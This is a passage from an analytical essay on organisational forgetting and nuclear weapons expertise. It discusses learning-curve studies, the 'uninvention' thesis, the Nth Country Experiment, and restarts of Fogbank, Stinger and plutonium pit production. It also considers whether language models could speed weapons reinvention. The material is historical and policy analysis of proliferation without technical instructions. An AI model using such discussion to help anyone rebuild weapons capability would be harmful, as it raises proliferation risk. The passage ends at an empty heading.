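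The learning side of the model has similar problems. Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, another study of the yards, found that accounting for investment in equipment changed the estimates of learning, and that some of the apparent gains in productivity came from lower quality. If a yard got faster partly because it bought better cranes and partly because it accepted worse welds, its workers had learned less than one would infer from the output figures, and so had less to forget.

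The value of 0.96 in the worked example matches C. Lanier Benkard's estimate from a 2000 study of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. Benkard's data on each aircraft showed that the labour needed rose after production slowed, which an ordinary learning curve can't explain. The estimates implied that Lockheed lost about 39% of its stock of experience in a year, leaving the 61% in the example. Lockheed later built a different version of the aircraft. Benkard allowed for this and found that experience with the old version carried over only partly.

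Benkard's study therefore seems a better guide than the first Liberty ship estimate, although it covers only one product at one company. The b in the example is only illustrative and does not come from his study. Combining a d from one study with a b from elsewhere is also rough, because a model with more forgetting usually needs a steeper learning curve to fit the same data.

### Forgetting or staff turnover

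A falling K could mean that workers forgot, or that the workers who remembered had left. Studies of shipyards and aircraft factories can't easily separate these causes because they have data on the organisation, not on each worker. They treat a welder's experience as equally useful whether the welder left last year or stayed. Some researchers have tried to correct for this by including hiring and departure rates. But the departure rate counts veterans and recent recruits equally, even though an organisation loses much more know-how when a veteran leaves.

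David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, avoided this problem by studying ambulance companies in Mississippi. They had records of trauma calls from 1991 to 2005 that showed which paramedic attended each one. They measured performance by the time from dispatch to arrival at hospital. Their main analysis of the companies covered about 140,000 calls from 2001 to 2005.

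David and Brachet first treated each company's experience as a single stock and found that the company kept about 70% of it per quarter, or about 25% over a year. When they separated paramedics who stayed from those who left, they found that companies kept about 77% of the stayers' experience per quarter, but only about 37% of the experience of those who had gone. Over a year, that compounds to roughly 35% for paramedics who stayed and 2% for those who left. David and Brachet attribute about 62% of the forgetting to turnover and the rest to the decay of individual skill.

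Adding the usual hiring and departure rates did not change these estimates, which weakens earlier studies that used such rates to decide whether turnover mattered. However, ambulance crews differ from factory teams, and the time savings were modest. A paramedic with 50% more experience saved about 40 seconds on a call that took 36 minutes on average.

The table shows how much the choice of study matters. It uses b = 0.32 throughout, so the last column compares rates of forgetting and does not predict what would happen to ambulances or ships.

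| Estimate | Share kept each month (d) | Stock left after a year without work | Unit cost after that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships | 0.75 | 3% | 3.0 times as high |
| David and Brachet, ambulances | 0.89 | 24% | 1.6 times as high |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 0.96 | 61% | 1.17 times as high |
| Thompson, Liberty ships, if forgetting is zero | 1.00 | 100% | Unchanged |

If most organisational forgetting comes from staff turnover, a lapsed program is worse off than studies of individual skill suggest, because the refresher training that restores a surgeon's technique can't recover what a dead colleague knew. This is why weapons laboratories worry more about their nuclear weapons designers ageing than about their skills getting rusty.

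### What remains when one person leaves

A departure also affects the people who stay. *The Value of Specific Knowledge* used deployments to study what happened when a military doctor left a care team. Costs rose by 3% to 5%, mainly because patients received more specialist care, with no visible reduction in hospital stays or emergency visits. The remaining staff had lost access to what the absent doctor knew about the patients.

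*The Value of Specific Information* (Schwab, 2021), an earlier draft of the same research, points out that this happened despite heavy investment in electronic health records. This is relevant to an archive because the patients' files were up to date and the new doctors were qualified to read them, yet something useful was still lost. But the effect was small, so the records and the remaining staff presumably preserved most of what mattered.

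Even simple factory work seems to depend on who works with whom. In *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover*, Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2022) traced nearly 50 million mobile devices to the factory conditions where they were made, and identified turnover as an important influence on reliability. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Employee Turnover Costs More Than You Think*, Moon attributes this to workers' jobs being interconnected, even when each requires little skill. The transactional knowledge Sims describes would be at least as vulnerable in a program with many specialties.

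These studies measure what happens when some people leave a working team. They probably understate how much know-how is lost when the whole team disperses, because the people who stay can normally explain things to the newcomers.

### What the model leaves out

The standard model represents everything an organisation knows as a single number, K. Suppose the airliner factory remembers 99% of its work but has forgotten how to make one part of the landing gear. The model counts this as a 1% fall in K and predicts a rise in unit cost of about 0.3%. But the factory can't deliver any aircraft until it relearns how to make the part, buys it or changes the design.

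Losing a supplier causes the same difficulty. A company may have bought a component for so long that none of its staff ever knew how to make it, so its K doesn't measure whether the component is still available. Suppliers can also forget. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer and found that forgetting affected how much their quality improved. The best-known weapons example of a critical item is Fogbank, a nuclear warhead material that the United States stopped making and later needed again.

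The model also becomes implausible over long periods. In the worked example, the stock falls below one aircraft after a little over nine years, and from then on the model predicts that the next aircraft will cost more than the first one did. After thirty years, the predicted cost is about 110 times the old level, or about 25 times the cost of the first aircraft. That is hard to believe, since a company with drawings, test results and a few surviving aircraft should do at least as well as one that started with none. A more realistic model would include a floor for the knowledge that lasts in documents and products, but data from factories that never closed can't be used to estimate that floor.

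No comparable rate for weapons work seems to have been published. Governments keep the labour records secret, and a program that makes a few complicated things produces little data for estimating one. Benkard's 0.96 can therefore show how the model works, but it would be a mistake to use it to predict when a particular country will have forgotten how to make a weapon.

Decay seems likely to make work slower and more expensive long before it makes the work impossible, as long as no critical item is wholly lost. This fits Dennis's description of missing tacit knowledge as a "show slower". If a critical item is wholly lost, the program will stop at that point until its staff recover the item, reinvent it or find a substitute, however much else they remember.

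## The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi made a bolder claim about nuclear weapons than anyone has made about ships or airliners. They argued that the know-how could die out so completely that a later generation would have to invent the weapons again, which is what they meant by uninvention. They were answering a group of prominent American scholars who had written that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished". MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprinted the article almost unchanged. Its argument has four steps:

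1. Designing and making nuclear weapons takes judgement that people gain through practice and have never fully written down.
2. This judgement passes mainly from person to person, so each new nuclear state has had to work much of it out again.
3. If design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, nobody would be left to pass the judgement on.
4. A state that then wanted the weapons could not simply copy them from the old records and objects. It would have to reinvent them.

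MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the weapons would be uninvented in an important but "qualified" sense. They did not say that rebuilding them would be impossible. They compared it to the work of archaeologists who have taught themselves to make Stone Age tools. This took the archaeologists a lot of practice, and nobody can be sure that they use the same methods as Stone Age people did.

The know-how would last about two generations, at a reasonable guess. Someone who finished training at 35, just before production stopped, might still be able to advise a new team 45 years later, at 80.

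No established nuclear power has disarmed for nearly that long, so the argument relies on an analogy between a future government reading its own files from two generations earlier and a foreign government reading stolen ones. The analogy seems fair in that both lack the original experts. But the future government might have a fuller archive than any spy could steal, and two more generations of ordinary technology.

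### What weapons designers say they know

The founders of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, badly underestimated the job. An early plan provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of this growth came from a decision to do extra work on the site, but much of it was needed to solve practical problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

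So textbook physics was not enough. That doesn't prove that the other knowledge the physicists needed was tacit, because they might have lacked explicit knowledge that engineers in other fields already had. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that historians have not studied this closely enough to settle it.

For more direct evidence, they interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories about unclassified matters. The designers used large computer programs to predict the results of nuclear tests, and called a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured figure. The designers needed judgement to decide when to trust the programs. One of them tried to put all of this judgement into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

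MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees said that a new designer took five years to become useful and about ten to train fully. Dennis also gives roughly ten years, even for an excellent astrophysicist. He writes that the United States had only fifty fully experienced designers at the height of the Cold War. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees counted about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and a peak of eighty around 1976, while another counted about seventy in the late 1980s. The number presumably depends on who counts as "good", but none of these counts exceeds eighty.

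Some of this knowledge was held by groups rather than by individual designers. Junior designers learned by working beside senior ones, who reviewed their proposals severely. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty got a place in the testing schedule. Factory workers also learned to fill the gaps in the written specifications. Designers at Livermore, the second American design laboratory, answered 150 to 200 queries a month about each weapon system from factory staff asking whether a slightly imperfect part mattered.

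The designers had a motive to exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and if people can learn weapons design only by testing, that is a good argument against a ban. However, the minority of designers who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge had a role. The laboratories' computer specialists might have been expected to say that their programs were enough, but none of those interviewed argued this, and some gave good reasons to doubt it. This lack of dissent makes the designers' testimony more convincing.

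The testimony may not apply to every nuclear weapon. All but the oldest interviewees had spent their careers on highly refined weapons, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that simpler ones may depend less on judgement. The interviewees could be right about how long their own work takes to learn, but that is little evidence of how long it would take to build a simple weapon.

### How the work spread

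If documents were enough, a state with a good description of a working bomb should finish much sooner than the state that invented it. MacKenzie and Spinardi give these approximate dates for the five best-documented programs:

| Program | Start | First test | Years taken | Had staff from an earlier program? | Began by copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
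| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, requested 70 people and was asked why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. It did give the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

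Besides information, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos as part of its wartime mission. Some of them helped write a manual from memory, but each had seen only part of the work. In 1944, British planners expected their whole atomic research establishment to need a staff of under 400. By 1952 the program had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The British design also ended up different from the one they had meant to copy.

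These cases support the claim that documents did not make the job easy, but they are weaker evidence that the need for tacit knowledge made it hard. Every one of these states also had to produce the nuclear material, a huge industrial task in itself. The Soviet Union was recovering from a devastating war, and other British departments were reluctant to release skilled staff. For such reasons, MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate how many months or years it takes to design a weapon.

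France's experience is hard to reconcile with the view that contact with an earlier program is decisive. France took as long as Britain to develop nuclear weapons, apparently without copying anyone and without staff who had designed weapons at Los Alamos. Britain's head start may have been worth little, or France may have had other advantages that made up for not having one.

Livermore comes closer to a fair test because it did not have to produce its own material. The American government opened it in 1952, and its staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written down. Even so, its first two tests failed in 1953, the first leaving the test tower standing, and it had no successful test until March 1955. But its designers had deliberately tried something new, so their failures are better evidence of how hard it is to innovate than of whether a team can copy an old design from documents.

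As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every foreign program succeeded at its first test, although several had failures later. They acknowledge that this is evidence against a strong version of their thesis. If the know-how were very hard to acquire without a teacher, some first attempts should have failed. Reinvention seems to have been slow and expensive, but it worked reliably for states that kept at it.

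### The Nth Country Experiment

Critics of the thesis often cite the Nth Country Experiment, a secret project that Livermore ran in the 1960s to find out whether newcomers could design a nuclear weapon from public sources. It was named for the unknown "Nth" country that might get the bomb next. In a collection of newly declassified documents, the National Security Archive (2025) describes who took part and how the laboratory managed them.

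The Livermore project began in the spring of 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The managers had expected the project to last a year, but it took about three, with the participants working part-time for a total of "three man years". The laboratory's experts judged that the weapon they designed would have worked.

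The managers tried to keep expert judgement out by having the participants communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. The barrier was imperfect, since the participants worked at a weapons laboratory, and their report has a section on possible security leaks there and in published sources. The government has censored that section.

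The result seriously undermines the first step of the argument if that step means that nobody can design a nuclear weapon without an apprenticeship. Three man-years is also far less than the ten years it takes to train one American designer, so producing a single workable design evidently requires much less judgement than looking after a modern arsenal.

But a paper design leaves most of the work undone. According to *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a historical essay, designing a bomb on paper is "nothing doing" compared with producing the material and then making and assembling the parts without getting killed. The experiment's participants assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories, factories and several hundred staff. Much of the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe belongs to people who work in such places.

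Dobson and Selden could also use Livermore's computers and technical services, which a real newcomer might lack. They were confident in their design but did not learn whether experienced designers agreed until after their final briefing there. A country with no such designers would have needed another way to check its design.

James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, said that all of the participants were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. He called the experiment a success but did not conclude that documents were enough. He told officials that most technical people would think it much harder to transfer "knowledge and understanding" than a set of blueprints.

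### The advantages of starting later

A state rebuilding its arsenal would know from the start that the weapons can work. Nobody knew this in 1942, and the uncertainty caused political as well as technical difficulties. Dennis describes how Vannevar Bush, who organised American wartime research, had three successive scientific committees study the question before he asked President Roosevelt to approve a full-scale effort. A later government could skip these feasibility studies.

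MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this point. They say that earlier programs show how hard the task is, so later ones can plan better and avoid some dead ends. But knowing that something is possible doesn't teach anyone how to do it. The Soviet team knew that the American bomb worked and had a description of it, but still needed four years.

Later states can also buy equipment that earlier ones had to build. In their newspaper article, MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that Iraq was very successful at buying equipment before the 1991 Gulf War, but still needed time to learn to use it. Dennis similarly argues that the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan apparently offered Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, but that it is unclear who in Libya could have operated it.

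However, Iraq and Libya were short of experienced people, and an industrial country two generations from now might not be. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the line between explicit and tacit knowledge moves as engineers build skills into machines, so nobody can simply extrapolate from the 1940s. This is a bigger concession than they seem to think, because if ordinary industry automates a skill during the gap, it no longer matters whether anyone in the weapons program remembers it.

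Civilian work can preserve relevant skills too. Alisa Carrigan observes in Physics Today that successful nuclear states have almost always staffed their programs with their own citizens, many of whom had trained abroad in civilian laboratories. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Unemployed Soviet weapons scientists did not leave in large numbers to work for such states after 1991, though Western governments had feared they would.

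Even the original American program drew much of its tacit knowledge from outside weapons work. Dennis mentions that a great many American physicists of the 1930s had been amateur radio enthusiasts, who had learned to build and repair electronic equipment as a hobby. A long gap in weapons work would therefore do less damage to expertise if neighbouring fields stayed active, and more if the country had also closed its civilian nuclear industry.

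Finally, a government might settle for something cruder than its old weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nothing in their research rules out people willing to take short cuts building a crude weapon reasonably quickly, and that South Africa did this to some extent. Their thesis is thus strongest for a state that wants its old, sophisticated arsenal back, and much less reassuring about one that would be satisfied with a few simple weapons.

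### Los Alamos without testing

A country can stop practising part of the work without disarming. MacKenzie and Spinardi warned that a ban on nuclear testing could cause some of the same loss of expertise, and the halt in US testing in 1992 was a partial trial of this.

In *Representing Time*, McNamara (2002) studied what happened to the weapons community at Los Alamos. During the Cold War, each experimental project took between six months and five years, and many overlapped. Newcomers learned by taking part. A successful test also showed everyone that the people responsible were competent. When testing ended, Los Alamos lost its main way of training experts and checking their competence.

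In 1995 the Department of Energy adopted a replacement called stockpile stewardship, which aims to keep existing weapons safe and reliable without nuclear tests by using computer simulations, smaller experiments, inspections and old test data. This changed the experts' work. One told McNamara, "We're not designers anymore," and said they had become assessors. A senior designer whom she calls Robert pointed out that lawyers have the bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but nuclear tests had been the only equivalent for weapons designers. He asked who would certify the experts' eventual replacements.

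McNamara's study is good evidence that people at Los Alamos feared losing their skills. It can't show how much skill they lost, and it is hard to see what could, because the best measure of a designer's judgement was a nuclear test. Without tests, a laboratory's staff might lose skill without noticing, or worry about a loss that isn't happening.

McNamara describes how each test brought together physicists, engineers, materials experts, machinists and technicians, and how the long preparations renewed the links between these groups. The end of testing therefore threatened the know-how that lets different specialists work together, as well as the skill of the designers. At the same time, stewardship demanded new expertise, such as the ability to predict how weapons age.

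This suggests that expertise can change in kind as well as diminish. An orchestra that gives up concerts to record film soundtracks may forget some of its old repertoire but become very good at recording. Whether it has declined depends on what it has to play next. Similarly, after thirty years of stewardship, a laboratory might understand ageing weapons better than any Cold War designer did and still struggle to produce a new one.

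Los Alamos never closed, so its experience is only a mild version of what a disarmed state would face. It was still responsible for the weapons and had senior designers who could teach newcomers. A program that had been shut for two generations would have neither advantage.

### How long reinvention might take

Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower". He thinks it will be hard for others to stop a state that makes nuclear weapons a priority and has time, resources and a civilian nuclear power program. He gives North Korea as an example.

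This view is compatible with the uninvention thesis. Having to reinvent the weapons would cause a delay, and the disagreement is about how long. The original American program had no predecessor and took about three years, so reinventing everything could be fairly quick, at least for a rich country with wartime priorities and many of the world's best physicists. China took about nine years. Both times are much shorter than the two-generation gap that is supposed to make reinvention necessary.

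Other governments would have to know about the program to make use of a delay of several years. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that American intelligence knew a good deal about even South Africa's small, secret program.

### Making disarmament hard to reverse

Ritchie uses the thesis in this modest form. He accepts that no process can guarantee irreversibility, and that a disarmed state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so. He therefore treats irreversibility as a spectrum. At one end, a state has taken its weapons apart but kept the components. Further along, it has abandoned all means of producing weapons. Further still, it might restrict its civilian nuclear industry, though this would conflict with its right to peaceful nuclear energy under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

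On this account, a weapons complex is a network of materials, competencies, institutions and shared meanings, including beliefs about why the weapons are needed. Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, a country stops producing the technology, but the other elements survive and the country can reconnect them fairly easily. In strong decline, the elements themselves decay as records disappear and experts die, and the remaining pieces no longer fit together. Uninvention, in MacKenzie and Spinardi's sense, would be a case of strong decline.

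Ritchie's main example is the United States in the 1990s. After the Cold War, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, ambitious officers had less reason to specialise in them, and the Pentagon merged or abolished nuclear weapons offices. Critics complained of "structural" disarmament that nobody had openly chosen. The government eventually intervened before weak decline became strong decline.

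The example shows that a weapons complex takes constant effort to maintain, and that a government can halt the decline if it notices in time and still wants the weapons. Tacit knowledge is only one of the things that would have to fade, and Ritchie gives at least as much attention to political intent. A society that had come to regard nuclear weapons as people now regard slavery would be unlikely to rebuild them even if it remembered how.

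### Does AI weaken the thesis?

Before the recent advances in AI, MacKenzie and Spinardi described tacit knowledge as a major barrier to building human knowledge into intelligent machines. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, suggest that this barrier is weakening. They argue that language models may replace some of the skilled people a weapons program needs. In the worst case, they say, leading systems could rival whole weapons design teams within a few years, especially by "compressing tacit knowledge".

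Allison and Herzog are writing about states that might seek the bomb for the first time, and they put their argument into a simple model:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is the ability of would-be nuclear states to avoid detection at time t, D is the ability of everyone else to detect them, and RAI is the Relative Advantage Index. Allison and Herzog set P at 20 and D at 50 initially, so the index starts at −30, which means the detectors are ahead. They assume that AI makes P grow quickly at first and level off later, while D improves in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis.

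The model is useful for thinking about what would happen if AI spread this kind of expertise. It is not evidence that AI can do so, because its authors chose the starting values and growth rates. They say they did not intend it to make predictions.

Allison and Herzog also discuss a more sceptical argument by Montgomery, who suggested in 2025 that states may struggle to build new technologies into their nuclear programs, as they often did in the past. They reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who can use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations.

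The comparison is imperfect because Ukraine's hobbyists already had the skill the army needed, flying drones. Using a language model well is a different skill from making a weapon. The reply shows that states could probably adopt AI, but not that AI would give them the missing know-how.

AI could matter for a disarmed state just by making reinvention faster. Suppose rebuilding would take five years and inspectors would notice after one. Other governments would then have four years to react. If AI cut the rebuilding time to two years and the inspectors were no quicker, those governments would have only one year. The weapons would still have been "uninvented" in MacKenzie and Spinardi's sense, but the world would be much less safe than that word implies.

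## Weapons production that had to be restarted

Governments have several times stopped making a weapon, or part of one, and wanted it again years later. These restarts are the closest historical test of whether lost expertise can be recovered. Most of the work was done before capable language models existed, so it can't show how much a model would have helped, but it gives some idea of what was missing and so helps in judging whether a model could have supplied it.

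### Scattered, unrecorded or unknown

Suppose a family buys an old house and the heating keeps failing. A diagram of the pipes is somewhere in twenty boxes of the previous owner's papers, so the knowledge in it is recorded but scattered. The previous owner also knows that one valve has to be opened before the others, but never wrote it down. That knowledge is unrecorded, though a living person has it.

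The pipes in the attic are a different problem. The neighbour's chimney keeps them from freezing, but nobody in either house realises this. When the neighbour stops lighting fires, the pipes freeze. The previous owner doesn't know why, and the reason isn't in the papers.

The family could find the diagram by searching and learn about the valve with a phone call, but somebody would have to investigate the house to find out about the chimney. Discussions of tacit knowledge are mostly about cases like the valve, where somebody knows what to do. Cases like the chimney are easier to overlook, because people can succeed for years without knowing everything their success depends on. This may be why Harrison struggled so much to build a second laser even though he already had a working one.

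### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which the Navy carries on submarine-launched missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank until about 1989. The government then dismantled the production line and kept only a pilot plant, which could make small amounts for tests. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, began a program to extend the life of the W76 and needed Fogbank again.

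The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that NNSA had lost the know-how during this gap of only about a decade. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left.

NNSA recognised the risk at the beginning and planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and work on a substitute material in case Fogbank proved too difficult.

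Very little of this happened as planned. The new plant was Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and get the equipment ready. NNSA and the contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied, and the warhead program's manager had no authority to settle the dispute. The plant opened about a year after its target date of March 2005, which halved the time for relearning. NNSA had also stopped paying for work at the pilot plant in 2003, because other warheads had a higher priority, and resumed only in 2004.

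NNSA dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In a review of an earlier warhead refurbishment, NNSA described the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" as often wrong.

In March 2007 NNSA found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called Code Blue, which made Fogbank a priority for the weapons laboratories and factories. By NNSA's account, successful production began in spring 2008. The first refurbished warhead followed in September 2008, a year late.

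### What Fogbank cost

Popular accounts say that NNSA regained the know-how over about five years and for $92 million. They get the $92 million by adding $23 million for the substitute material to $69 million for production problems. But GAO's figure of $69 million already includes the $23 million:

| Part of the overrun | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the Fogbank production problems | $22 million |
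| Developing the substitute | $23 million |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant in Texas on standby | $24 million |
| Total | $69 million |

So the published total counts the substitute twice, and NNSA spent only $22 million of the overrun directly on getting Fogbank right. However, the overrun excludes costs NNSA had planned from the start, including those of the new plant. GAO doesn't give the full cost of regaining the know-how, which could therefore be well above $92 million.

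The five years don't match GAO's dates very well either. Successful production came in 2008, about eight years after NNSA's first plans in 2000 but only about two years after the new plant opened. The longer period includes years when NNSA was mostly constructing the plant.

GAO pointed out that the delay in opening the plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the warhead. This suggests that NNSA might have finished on time, despite the lost knowledge, if it had opened the plant on schedule. GAO may have been inclined toward this view because Congress had asked it to examine management, but the dates support it. A language model could not have ended the dispute over safety rules or put up the building faster.

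### Whether NNSA really forgot

In August 2009, NNSA said in a statement that it "did not lose the recipe" (reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, 2009). It blamed its difficulties on the closure of the old plant and said that retirements had made rebuilding harder. On this account, the difficulties were those of starting any complicated production line.

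This is hard to reconcile with a plan that set aside two years for relearning the process, and NNSA had told GAO the previous December that it generally agreed with the audit. NNSA also had an obvious reason to play down an embarrassing story. But the two accounts may be compatible. A written recipe can survive without being enough to make the product, so one official could truthfully say that the agency still had the recipe while another said that it had lost the knowledge.

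Los Alamos published another explanation in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. The new team's failures resembled some that the original scientists had noted. Investigators eventually found that the old product had depended on a condition that the original makers met without knowing it mattered. Nobody had documented, tested or deliberately controlled it.

The original Fogbank process depended on a condition that the staff at Y-12 did not know about, so they could not have recorded it or taught it to their successors. If Y-12 had kept the old plant running, they would probably have gone on making good Fogbank without ever finding out why the process worked. Their ignorance became a problem only when a new team had to rebuild the process elsewhere. By the end, that team understood the material better than the people who had invented it.

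This case gives the strongest support to the premise, in the sceptical argument about AI, that surviving records don't contain the missing knowledge. The records may still have been of some use, because the original scientists had noted similar failures, and a good reader might have treated those notes as a clue. Nobody knows whether a language model with all the old files would have guessed the cause sooner. The team would still have had to test its guesses, including any wrong ones.

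NNSA says the new Fogbank is "as good as, if not better than" the original and meets its design requirements. It bases this judgement on evidence other than nuclear tests.

### Finding a substitute instead

NNSA returned to the substitute in March 2007. Computer models had improved since 2001, so Los Alamos was more confident that it could predict how a different material would behave. It planned to certify the substitute by the end of 2009. The Navy preferred Fogbank, which had a proven record in nuclear tests, and NNSA stayed with Fogbank once production succeeded. Still, better modeling had made substitution easier during the gap, without anyone having to remember how Fogbank was made.

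The same audit covers a failed substitution. While refurbishing the B61 bomb, NNSA needed a material it no longer made. It spent $11 million trying to develop a better one but couldn't produce a suitable replacement, so it reused the original material, some of which it recovered from retired bombs.

NNSA had wanted a better material only because the old one failed tests based on a military requirement from the 1960s. The military no longer needed the bomb to meet that requirement, but two years passed before it told NNSA, and another two before it formally changed it. NNSA correctly followed the requirement in its files, but it was out of date, and anyone who relies on an archive runs the same risk.

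### Stinger missiles

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile that American forces first received in 1981. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States sent Ukraine nearly 2,000 from its own stocks and wanted to replace them, but the Pentagon had not bought any for about 18 years. Greg Hayes, then head of the manufacturer Raytheon, told analysts that some components were no longer sold and that the company would have to redesign some of the electronics, as Janes (2022) reported.

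According to Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023), Raytheon had blueprints for the Stinger from the Carter administration, which ended in 1981, but still brought back retired engineers to teach its employees how to build the missile. This is fairly good evidence that some of the know-how was in people's heads and not in the drawings. If Raytheon had waited another twenty years, many of those engineers would probably have died. AI tools for capturing experts' knowledge are meant to prevent this kind of loss.

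It is less clear what the retirees taught. They may have passed on skills that no drawing could convey, or they may only have supplied missing facts and saved people the trouble of working through old drawings, as some of the experts in Collins's laser study did.

Wes Kremer, who ran the Raytheon division responsible, expected the first new Stinger missiles to take about 30 months. He attributed this mainly to setting up the factory and training people, according to TurDef's *Raytheon asks retirees assistance to restart Stinger production*. When the Army placed its four-year, $624 million order in May 2022, the Pentagon expected delivery in 2026. GovConWire's *Raytheon Secures $624M Contract to Restock Army Stinger Missiles; Wes Kremer Quoted* (2022) gives the number of missiles as 1,300, while TurDef gives 1,700. The contract covered missiles as well as preparation, so the cost of relearning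 can't be determined from its total value.

Kremer's statement that the Stinger had been "out of production for 20 years" was true only of American orders. Janes reported that Raytheon was already making Stingers for a foreign customer. Motor production had not stopped either. L3Harris (2024), which owns the motor supplier, says the plant that took over the work in 2007 has made about 9,000 flight motors and 2,000 launch motors, for foreign sales and for the Army's program to extend the life of old missiles. The U.S. Army's *Stinger maintenance work to increase service life, reliability* describes that program, which returned ageing Stingers to the inventory.

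Under the standard model of forgetting, the small amount of production that continued for a foreign customer had kept adding to Raytheon's experience. Even so, the company needed its retirees and expected to wait two and a half years. A program with no foreign customer would presumably have been in a worse position. Some of the wait, however, was for factory equipment and new parts that any large increase in production would have required.

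### Plutonium cores

The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores, called pits, for the American stockpile of nuclear warheads between 1952 and 1989. Production stopped amid public protest, after the FBI and environmental regulators raided the plant. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against new production, says the Department of Energy has since tried "again and again" to restart it.

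Steady, large-scale production of cores stopped in 1989, but Los Alamos and Livermore continued to make them for nuclear tests until 1992. Los Alamos later made about thirty for the stockpile in a short run that began in 2007.

The records for the cores are much better than those for Fogbank. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes from Rocky Flats, stored in a Denver vault and filled with reports, data and laboratory notebooks on paper. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) has since devoted an issue of its magazine to how it preserves, protects and shares what its staff know. If the main problem with the cores is finding the right page, a language model that could search the whole collection might help a lot.

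But the public record doesn't show that this is the main problem. NNSA has planned since 2018 to make 30 cores a year at Los Alamos and 50 a year at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. The law required at least 10 in the 2024 fiscal year, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether NNSA had met the requirement, a spokesman declined to answer because the information was classified.

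In April 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" production (Salem, 2026, in *EnergySec*), nearly 37 years after Rocky Flats stopped. His department was aiming for 100 cores during the current administration and 80 a year by 2030. However, the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* reports that the Savannah River plant is now due for completion in September 2035, at a cost of over $22 billion, and that equipment installation at Los Alamos has also fallen behind. Unless the Savannah River schedule changes, Los Alamos would have to make all 80 by itself to meet the 2030 target, far more than NNSA planned for it.

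Nobody has published a reliable cost estimate for the whole effort, and as of April 2026 GAO was still waiting for one that met its standards. GAO had also been asking since 2020 for a single schedule covering all the plutonium work, but NNSA had not produced one, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). According to Liang's *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings* (2026), NNSA defended the two-site plan at public hearings in May, while members of Congress questioned the delays and overruns.

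These delays don't prove that the United States has forgotten how to make plutonium cores, because NNSA is late with many other projects too. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reviews 28 of the agency's large construction projects and puts their combined overrun at $4.8 billion, up from $2.1 billion in 2023. Two uranium-processing buildings account for about 80% of it. GAO links the overruns to weak project management by contractors, poor work by suppliers and rising prices. These problems would probably have delayed the plutonium buildings even if every Rocky Flats veteran were still working.

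Expertise in building nuclear factories can also lapse. Y-12 was out of practice at building factories when it built the Fogbank plant. An archive about making cores would be little help in restoring that skill.

### British submarines

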